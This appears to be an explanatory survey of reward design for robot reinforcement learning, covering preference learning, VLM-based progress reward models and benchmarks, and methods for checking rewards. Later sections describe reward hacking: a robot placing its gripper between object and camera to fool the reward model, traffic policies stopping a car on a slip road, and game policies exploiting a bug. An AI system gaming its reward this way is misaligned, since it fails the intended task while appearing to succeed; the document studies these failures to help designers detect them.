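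Later methods use neural networks. GAIL (2016) trains one to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the robot's, much as VICE separates a user's success images from the robot's own. Methods like GAIL reward the robot for behaving like the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator pauses before every grasp, the robot may be rewarded for pausing too. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can instead score progress on the task directly, without requiring the robot to copy anyone.

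### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts went better than to give either one a score. In *preference learning*, a person watches pairs of video clips and picks the better one, and a network learns rewards that agree with these choices. The usual way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If the network gives clips A and B total rewards of R_A and R_B, the probability that the person prefers A is

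P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

Suppose the robot sets a mug down gently in clip A, which gets 2 points, and drops it the last few centimetres in clip B, which gets 0.5. The predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Training brings the two totals closer together if people choose A only half the time, and moves them further apart if people always choose A.

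The probability depends only on the difference between the two attempts' totals, so adding 10 points to both doesn't change it. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether either attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey of progress rewards that the result may depend on whether one consistent score can represent the preferences. No score can if people prefer a fast attempt to a tidy one, a tidy one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a fast one.

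A VLM can make the comparisons instead of a person, as in Müller and Kudenko's method for learning a potential. Video of successful demonstrations also provides comparisons without extra labeling, because a later frame is usually closer to completion than an earlier one.

### What a general-purpose reward model sees and produces

Most general-purpose reward models are VLMs that receive an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", along with camera images. Zhang and colleagues describe three main kinds of visual input:

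- **One image.** This is fast to process but can be ambiguous. A mug beside the sink may mean that the robot hasn't started, or that it has taken the mug back out.
- **A history.** Video of the attempt so far can resolve the ambiguity, but takes longer to process.
- **A before-and-after pair.** This shows what the last action changed. To get total progress, however, the system has to add up many small changes along with their errors. A model that overestimates each of 100 changes by half a percentage point ends up 50 points too high.

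The output may be a score for how much of the task is complete, a change in that score, or a ranking of two attempts. A score or change that estimates how far the task has advanced is called a *progress reward*. Changes suit reinforcement learning well because they indicate whether the last action helped, while rankings first have to be converted into scores. ReWiND (2025), Robo-Dopamine (2025), RoboReward (2026) and Robometer (2026) combine these inputs and outputs in different ways:

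| Model | Visual input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Video so far | Progress score | A few demonstrations, plus rewound copies |
| Robo-Dopamine | Images of the start, the goal, and before and after an action | Change in progress | Over 3,400 hours of manipulation |
| RoboReward | Video of a whole attempt | Score from 1 to 5 | 45,072 scored examples |
| Robometer | Video so far | Progress, success and preferences between attempts | About 1.06 million recorded attempts |

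### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, because people collect them to train policies by imitation. A reward model trained only on these could give every training video the highest score and always be correct. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when they built RoboReward. Their main source was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of its datasets and used two methods to turn many of them into examples of failure.

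One way to turn a successful video into an unsuccessful example was to keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. The other way was to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot finished. A vision-language model then checked whether each new example deserved its score. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

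ReWiND plays parts of a video backwards to create examples in which progress falls. Wang and colleagues caution that reversed video can show physically implausible events and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, a reversed video of a robot placing a cup shows the robot picking it up, which does not look like a cup slipping out of the gripper.

Lee and colleagues also included RoboArena, a set of policy tests on one type of robot, with real failures and human scores. To find out what each source contributed, they trained a smaller version of RoboReward on different mixtures. The average distance between the predicted and correct scores was 0.845 with all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On RoboArena alone, this error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases. Real failures on one type of robot were evidently enough to train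 a model to judge that robot, but not others.

### Accurate scores and better policies

The RoboReward benchmark contains 2,831 examples with scores that people have checked, and its tasks do not appear in the training data. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, and the full GPT-5 had 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906, and the worst model had 1.607.

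The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another. RoboReward's error rose to 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot, so a good average doesn't guarantee the model will work in a new laboratory.

In simulation, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. Lee and colleagues saved a reward model at several points during its training and used each version to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. However, these were mostly versions of a single model, so the result is weaker evidence about how to choose between models that make different kinds of mistakes.

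They then trained a real arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. The policy had already learned from demonstrations but rarely succeeded at either task. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
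|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between human rewards and RoboReward is uncertain because there were so few trials. On the monkey task, human rewards led to 15 successes and RoboReward to 10, but two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the same task, 10 successes to 2, is much harder to attribute to chance. But repeated trials of a finished policy don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

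### Why learned progress scores beat learned success labels

Lee and colleagues chose a five-level progress score after comparing several kinds of reward in simulation. They trained a VLM to predict a success label, a continuous progress score or a five-level one, then used each prediction as the reward. Policies learned nearly as fast with either progress score as with the simulator's own reward, but much more slowly with the predicted success label.

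The simulator's own reward was also a success label, so these policies did not need feedback on partial progress. They had already learned from demonstrations and presumably succeeded often enough to improve without it. Errors in the learned label were more likely the problem.

Suppose a robot leaves a mug hanging over the edge of a shelf. A success model must output 0 or 1, so a mistake changes the reward by its full range. A progress model that outputs 5 instead of 4 is wrong by only a quarter of the range, and it still correctly scores this attempt above one in which the robot never touched the mug. Progress labels may also be easier to learn, because a near miss and a motionless robot get the same success label. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations.

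### A reward from an untrained model

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, obtained a progress score from a VLM without training it on rewards at all. They show the VLM the video so far, with a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. They ignore whatever the VLM would write and read the probability it gives to the word "True" as the next word. The reward at step t is

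rₜ = log p("True" | video up to step t, instruction).

An earlier method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video and asks the VLM to write a progress percentage for each one. Smaller open models do this badly. Chen and colleagues tested GVL and TOPReward with the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 497 successful attempts. The correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward. Robometer, trained on a million examples, reached 0.86.

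Any score that rises steadily with time would get a perfect 1 on this measure, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether the VLM's score depends on the instruction. Over 150 successful attempts, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction for a different task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6% for the answer "True". The VLM clearly distinguishes the right task from the wrong one, but it typically gives "True" a probability far below 50% even after the robot has finished the task. The score is therefore useful for comparing attempts, but a designer can't read it as the chance of success.

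Chen and colleagues detected success by combining the scores from two questions. When one successful and one failed attempt are picked at random, the combined score is higher for the success about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. The method is sensitive to the wording and format of the question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts only chat-style prompts, it ordered frames less well than GVL did.

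They used the scores to improve imitation learning on a real arm by giving more weight to the parts of each demonstration where the score rose. With 50 demonstrations per task, this improved results on all six tasks. Successes at placing a doll in a box, for example, rose from seven to ten out of ten. The policy never trained by trial and error on the score, so it could not learn to exploit the VLM's mistakes.

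### Learning from scratch with a progress reward

The results were much worse when robots had to learn from scratch by trial and error. In *RoboStep*, Zhang and colleagues used five progress models as rewards for 75 simulated manipulation tasks. Average success ranged from 4.4% with Robometer to 11.8% with SOLE-R1, another VLM-based model. RoboReward reached 8.1% and TOPReward 4.5%. A reward given only for success did about as well, at 8.8%. The simulators' own rewards reached 67.0%.

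A robot that starts with random movements rarely does anything that looks like progress on a whole task, so the scores probably gave it little guidance and a lot of noise. The policies that Lee and colleagues trained on a real arm already succeeded occasionally at the start of training.

In RoboStep, a language model splits the task into steps and writes a dense reward for each one. The VLM only checks whether the current step is complete, and if it is, the system switches to the next reward. The average success rate was 49.0%. Much of this improvement may come from the written rewards, which use exact positions from the simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of giving the VLM a simpler task.

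Wrongly accepting an unfinished step does more harm than wrongly rejecting a finished one. When Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors to the check, accepting 30% of unfinished steps reduced success from 94.0% to 21.8%, while rejecting 30% of finished steps reduced it only to 66.0%. The system can check again after a wrong rejection, but after a wrong acceptance it starts rewarding the robot for lifting a mug that it hasn't grasped.

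### Elapsed time mistaken for progress

The easiest way to label progress is by a frame's position in a successful demonstration. The frame a quarter of the way through gets 25%, so nobody has to label frames by hand. But if the demonstrator spends five seconds of a 20-second video lining up the gripper, the label rises by 25 percentage points while the task hardly advances. A model trained on such labels may learn to score elapsed time or general arm movement instead of progress. Its score can then keep rising while the robot is stuck against an obstacle.

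In November 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, introduced a model that measures progress against a reference. The user picks a few images from one successful demonstration and gives each a progress value pᵢ. For a new image, the model assigns a weight πᵢ to each reference image, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is

p̂ = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … + πₖpₖ.

If the model gives a weight of 0.3 to the image marked 25% and 0.7 to the image marked 70%, the score is 56.5%. The user can change the scale without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tested this on a drawer-closing task with three reference images. When they changed the value of the middle image from 20% to 60%, the model's score for that frame rose from 20.3% to 59.9%.

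They also replaced the time-based training labels with scores from large VLMs, which wrote a scoring guide for each task and then scored the frames of 16,321 successful and failed attempts. These scores did not have to rise over time.

Their test set has 1,101 attempts at 90 new tasks, and about 60% of the attempts are unsuccessful. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | All attempts | Successful | Unsuccessful |
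|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 11.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.0 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 18.5 | 15.5 | 20.9 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 8 billion parameters | 21.9 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 22.9 | 18.9 | 26.2 |

In one failed attempt, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box. The correct score fell from 70% to 0%, and the larger Yuheng model's score fell from 68% to 3%. Robometer's score was still 71%.

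When Liu and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter network on time-based labels, its error rose from 9.8 to 24.6 points, so the reference images alone do not explain the improvement. The time-based version also had to learn from successful attempts only, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

The comparison with other models favours Yuheng in two ways. Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra received reference images, which RoboReward and Robometer cannot use. The test labels also came from the same scoring procedure as Yuheng's training labels, although people checked and corrected the test labels. Liu and colleagues have not yet used Yuheng to train a policy.

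### Repeated actions and recovery from mistakes

A single image doesn't always show how much progress a robot has made. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects, where the first and second picks look nearly identical. A model without a record of earlier events may give both the same score. Yuheng has this weakness because it scores each new image separately. It may also confuse opening a drawer with closing it, since a half-open drawer looks the same in a still image either way.

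REMORA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, updates a small memory for each camera as new images arrive. It assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress, then uses the peak closest to its previous estimate as the new score. This prevents the score from jumping between stages but still allows it to fall. If an image could belong to a stage at 30% or one at 70%, averaging would give 50%, which matches neither.

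Wang and colleagues recorded 3,156 training episodes of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages and mistakes, such as dropped objects. The target score falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers.

On the bottle task, 25 of the 120 test episodes contained a mistake. REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points when it used the closest peak of its predicted distribution and 6.0 points when it used the median. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the frames slightly better, but its scores were much more jittery.

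The evidence for the memory itself is weaker. On the parcel task, the error was 1.10 points with the memory and 1.14 with four images spread over three seconds. Neither task required the robot to count repeated actions. Every episode ended in success, so these tests don't show how REMORA handles a task the robot never finishes. REMORA also needs labelled stages for each new task.

RoboStep handles repetition by counting completed steps. In simulation, policies learned to move up to ten objects in sequence, with three steps per object. A version without the step structure learned to move one object but failed on longer sequences.

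The count can also go backwards. Zhang and colleagues disturbed simulated robots during four tasks and used the VLM to identify which step each robot had returned to. The robots completed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 1.5% when the count could not go back. The policies had not been specifically trained to recover.

### Fine contact and slow models

A camera may not show that a peg is a millimetre out of line or that a grip is starting to slip. Many reward models lose further detail because they use only a few frames per attempt or score progress in broad levels. In the RoboStep experiments, replacing the simulator's rule for judging whether a step was complete with a VLM reduced average success on precise tasks from 28.3% to 16.5%. On objects with moving parts, such as drawers, success fell only from 77.1% to 69.2%.

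Zhang and colleagues suggest combining images with force, touch and joint measurements. REMORA uses wrist cameras and joint readings, while Liu and colleagues leave force and touch sensing for later work. Reward models have improved less at handling fine contact than at handling elapsed time.

Large models can also be too slow. A robot that takes ten actions a second needs each step's reward within a tenth of a second to keep up, and a VLM may have to process several images for every score. RoboReward avoids this by scoring each attempt once, at the end, but the robot then gets no feedback during the attempt. REMORA processes only the newest images and uses its memory in place of the older ones.

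RoboStep normally calls its VLM only when a rule suggests that a step of the task may be complete. Zhang and colleagues also tried calling it at fixed intervals. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 12.7% with a call every 16 steps and 31.4% with a call every 128. Each call can wrongly accept an unfinished step, so frequent checks can reduce success as well as speed.

### Policies that exploit the progress score

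A policy can exploit a progress model's mistakes just as it can exploit a success classifier's. For example, in *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to close a microwave door, using Robo-Dopamine's output as the reward, and saved the policy at regular intervals. The 20% of saved policies with the highest rewards had a true success rate of 0.5%. They gave Robo-Dopamine a single camera view, although its designers built it to combine several, so it may do better with its full input.

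Their own model judges movements instead of states. A network trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how an encoded version of the camera image should change over the next half-second. The main part of the reward is

cos θ × exp(−|log(d/d*)|),

where θ is the angle between the actual and predicted changes, d is the size of the actual change and d* is the predicted size. A change in the right direction but only half as large as predicted scores 0.5, and a change in the opposite direction scores below zero. A further penalty applies when the size is wrong, so a robot that stops partway through the task loses reward. With this reward, the policies learned to close both the microwave and a drawer almost every time, and the highest-scoring fifth of microwave policies had a success rate of 100%.

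Zhang and colleagues also tested the *Dream2Reward* model on 400 recordings of real robots. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a trained policy. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising how a person moves the robot.

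Liu and colleagues propose using Yuheng's score as a potential, so that a robot can't collect points by waiting near an object. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a progress score of 0.6, standing still would give 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 points per step. Their reward also includes a bonus once the score passes a success threshold. A policy could still earn that bonus by finding an unfinished state that Yuheng scores as complete.

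## Checking a reward before and after training

A loophole like the one in Yuheng's completion bonus might come to light only after hours of robot time. Cheaper checks can find many such faults earlier. A designer can work through them roughly in order of cost:

1. Imagine a few ways an episode could go, rank them by hand, and compare this ranking with their returns.
2. Compute the return of a recorded demonstration and of a known bad behaviour.
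3. Plot each reward term during training.
4. Watch what the trained policy does.
5. Test the policy in scenes that nobody had in mind when writing the reward.

### Ranking imagined episodes

Suppose a robot has to put a glass in a dish rack. It earns 10 points when the glass is in the rack, and loses 0.1 points per step and 3 points for each glass it breaks. The episode ends when the robot's glass is in the rack or broken, or after 100 steps.

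The designer imagines four episodes and ranks them from best to worst. In the careful episode, the robot puts the glass away in 60 steps. In the idle one, it stands still until time runs out. In the rushed one, it puts the glass away in 20 steps but knocks another glass to the floor. In the last, it drops the glass it is carrying after 10 steps. The table gives each episode's undiscounted return for several penalty sizes.

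| Penalty per broken glass | Careful | Idle | Rushed | Dropped | Pairs in the designer's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −10 | 5 | −4 | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 | −10 | 3 | −6 | 4 of 6 |
| 10 | 4 | −10 | −2 | −11 | 5 of 6 |
| 20 | 4 | −10 | −12 | −21 | 6 of 6 |

With the original penalty, the rushed episode has the highest return, so training would favour breaking a glass to save 40 steps. Any penalty above 18 points ranks the episodes in the designer's order, and the designer can find this out without any training.

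The designer should also rank a gamble in which the robot either puts the glass away carefully or drops it. With the 20-point penalty, trying has a higher expected return than standing idle whenever the robot succeeds more than 44% of the time. Under this reward, a robot that breaks half the glasses it picks up should therefore keep trying. Knox and colleagues found this kind of flaw in driving rewards.

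Discounting can also change the result, and Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* list it as a separate source of misalignment. With γ = 0.9, the careful episode returns −0.98 and the idle one −1.00, so the robot has almost no reason to put the glass away.

### Turning the ranking into a score

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The coefficient is

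(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, X is the number tied only in the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The four penalties in the table score 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A success-only reward for getting the glass into the rack has three pairs right, one wrong and two tied, for a score of 2/√24, or about 0.41.

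Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for tasks that go on indefinitely, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change it either. They suggest comparing trajectories with very different behaviour, such as those from policies partly trained on different rewards. On a small grid task, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200.

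The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, which can hide a serious error. In one of the paper's examples, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward wrongly ranks it above staying parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is still 0.67. A designer should look at which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

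In a user study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the grid task. They chose the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficients. But the test favoured the coefficients, because the "expert" ranking they were based on came from the same task score that decided which policies were better.

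In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners had a harder task: choosing all eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could compare the returns under their weights with an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not.

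The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so one or two people could have changed the result considerably. The lower average could come from one person whose reward always worked and four whose rewards never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since people changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. A count of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training a network. They replaced it with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns in each pair. On three simulated tasks, policies trained with these reward models did as well as or better than policies trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method.

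### Recordings, plots and camera angles

A reward should give a demonstration a higher return than a failure, but how much this check catches depends on which failure the designer picks. During the development of a new search method, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each generated reward gave an expert policy a higher return than random movements. The test rejected none of roughly 600 rewards, and the researchers dropped it. Random movements are probably too easy to beat. A better test would use a failure that a policy might learn, such as pacing in front of a door or throwing a package instead of pushing it.

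During training, plotting each reward term separately shows which ones account for changes in the total. In the glass example, the time penalty shrinks whether the robot puts the glass away faster or drops it sooner, because both shorten the episode. A plot of breakages distinguishes the two. At least one plot should show a measure of success that isn't part of the reward, because the total usually rises during training whether or not the robot is learning the task.

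Watching the policy can reveal faults that plots don't show, but the camera angle can hide them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded it. From that angle, an empty gripper can appear to hold the object, so a person watching the same video could also be fooled. A second camera that the reward doesn't use, or a reading of how far the gripper has closed, would show that the robot isn't holding the object.

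A VLM can review more video than a person, but it may be least reliable on the best policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared human and VLM ratings of task completion with the benchmark score, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The VLM did about as well on weak and middling policies, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on the strongest ones. People who looked at the clips also noticed that the camera angle hid the outcome in some of them, but the VLM scored those clips anyway.

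### When a higher reward means worse behaviour

The robot that hid the object was *reward hacking*, or scoring highly on the reward given while failing the intended task. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. They compare the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which is the reward used in training. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

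J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because a list that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much to the owner.

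Even the harmless omission becomes a problem if the robot can act at random, because the proxy can then give a worse robot the higher score. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 under the two-room proxy, and its work is worth 1 point to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9, although its work is worth 1.9 points to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The expected return under each reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well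 on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, since small changes are still possible among them.

By this standard, nearly every practical reward is hackable. But the definition applies even if the harm is tiny or training would never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict, and they wrote that designers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. For learned rewards, they advise training the policy in a controlled setting and validating it before using it elsewhere.

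*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested when reward hacking happens. It used nine flawed proxy rewards to train policies with networks of different sizes in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the proxies led to lower true reward, and with four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough.

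One of the abrupt changes occurred where cars join a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled into the traffic, which slightly slowed the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

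Four of the nine proxies included the right aims but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five measured the wrong quantity or covered too small an area, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a missing or badly measured aim is more serious than an imprecise weight.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when hacking occurred, so a good match on early policies offers little protection against it. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. The experiments were simulations and involved no physical robot, but the results give a designer good reason to repeat the checks after enlarging the network,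 training for longer or allowing finer control.

Learned rewards can have a similar problem. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training moves the policy into situations that the data doesn't cover. The policies that earned high scores from Robo-Dopamine without closing the microwave may be an example.

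Sometimes the problem is in the training environment rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, although the boundary is fuzzy. Some of Pan and colleagues' game-playing policies exploited a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they earned points for surviving without flying anywhere. The fix in that case is to repair the simulator, because changing the reward would leave the bug in place for other policies to exploit.

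### Tuning a reward until learning works

Designers often respond to failed training by changing the reward until training succeeds. This process selects rewards that suit the learning algorithm, but it doesn't ensure that they still reflect the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 22 of 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people designing rewards this way.

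The participants were mostly doctoral students and other university researchers with experience of reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, each had to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on any step that doesn't follow a meal, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

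When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards had an optimal policy that did the task properly, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. On the larger of the two grids, the walk between opposite corners could take 16 steps, and an agent becomes thirsty during such a walk about 81% of the time. A reward that makes a short trip worthwhile may therefore be too weak to justify a long one.

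A common cause was that people graded each state without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each grade is sensible, but together they make it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at most steps. Ranking that episode against one in which the agent eats would have exposed the problem.

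Booth and colleagues also found that people fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and settled on one that was correct at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

A larger computer experiment supports this finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the agent did during training, first with γ at 0.99 and then with γ at 0.8. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.07. Among 107 rewards that participants had written, correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from a single grid task, but the ranking of Jaeger and colleagues' driving rewards also changed with the number of samples per update.

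Automated search doesn't bring a reward closer to the task either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far generated rewards were from each benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based terms. On ten tabletop tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision for all four methods. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten, and it had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. Moving away from the benchmark's reward isn't necessarily an error, since that reward also contains handwritten guidance terms. But a better policy isn't evidence that the reward describes the task more accurately.

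Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. In the glass example, the task reward would keep its 20-point penalty. If that penalty taught a clumsy robot to stand still, the designer could use a smaller one in the training reward, change that reward as often as necessary, and still judge the finished policy by the task reward.

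### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can't rank episodes they haven't imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the robot treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a complete definition.

In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If the reward gives lava no penalty and the shortest route crosses it, a robot that optimises the reward as written will drive into the lava.

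The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the scenes they have in mind. Formally, the probability that Alice writes a reward w̃ when she really wants w* is proportional to

exp(β × expected true return in the training scenes),

where the return is for a robot that follows w̃, scored by w*. A larger β means that the robot trusts Alice more as a designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

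The training scenes contain no lava, so a reward that penalises it heavily, ignores it or rewards it would lead to the same behaviour there. Training therefore gives the robot no evidence about which of these Alice meant. Training does show that she dislikes grass, because her penalty changed the routes the robot took. To choose a route, the robot samples many possible true rewards and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. Some of the samples penalise lava, so the robot goes round it.

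Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot using this method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw sensor features for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to meet some lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. Inference was harder for the robot using inverse reward design because it had to match routes planned on these labels with a weighted sum of the raw features. In another test, this robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, and it headed for a target that both recognised.

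The method is hard to scale. To compute the probabilities exactly, the robot would have to consider every reward Alice might have written and work out the best behaviour for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this by sampling rewards, or by treating the behaviour that the written reward produces as a set of demonstrations and applying inverse reinforcement learning. The robot must still solve a planning problem as part of the inference, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for an arm that takes millions of steps to train. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, so it can't infer a concern about contact force from camera images that don't show it.

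Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like. A home robot might not cross a new rug, for example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

Their model of human error is also simple because it treats a designer's mistakes as random. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating written rewards as evidence, but their participants made systematic mistakes, such as grading states one at a time. If a robot's error model allows only for random mistakes, the robot could rely too heavily on a reward that makes it stand at the water forever.

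## Finding out whether the reward is what holds a project back

A robot arm may fail to learn to plug in a charger because its reward is bad. It may also fail because its random movements never reach the socket, its cameras can't see the prongs, or its gripper slips. A new reward would not fix the cameras or the gripper. The designer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and keeping the task, starting policy, learning algorithm and training time the same.

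### Replacing the reward with a person's judgement

Suppose a success classifier rewards the charger robot. To test the classifier, a person labels each attempt instead, and the robot trains again from the same starting policy. If it now learns, the classifier was the problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a real robot arm learned more from human labels than from either of two reward models. If the robot does no better with human labels, a more accurate classifier won't help.

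Having a person judge each attempt as a success or failure tests whether the reward measures success correctly, but not whether it gives the robot enough guidance to learn. If the robot never succeeds, even a perfect judge will give it zero every time. To test the guidance, the designer can add a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, and keep the same test for success.

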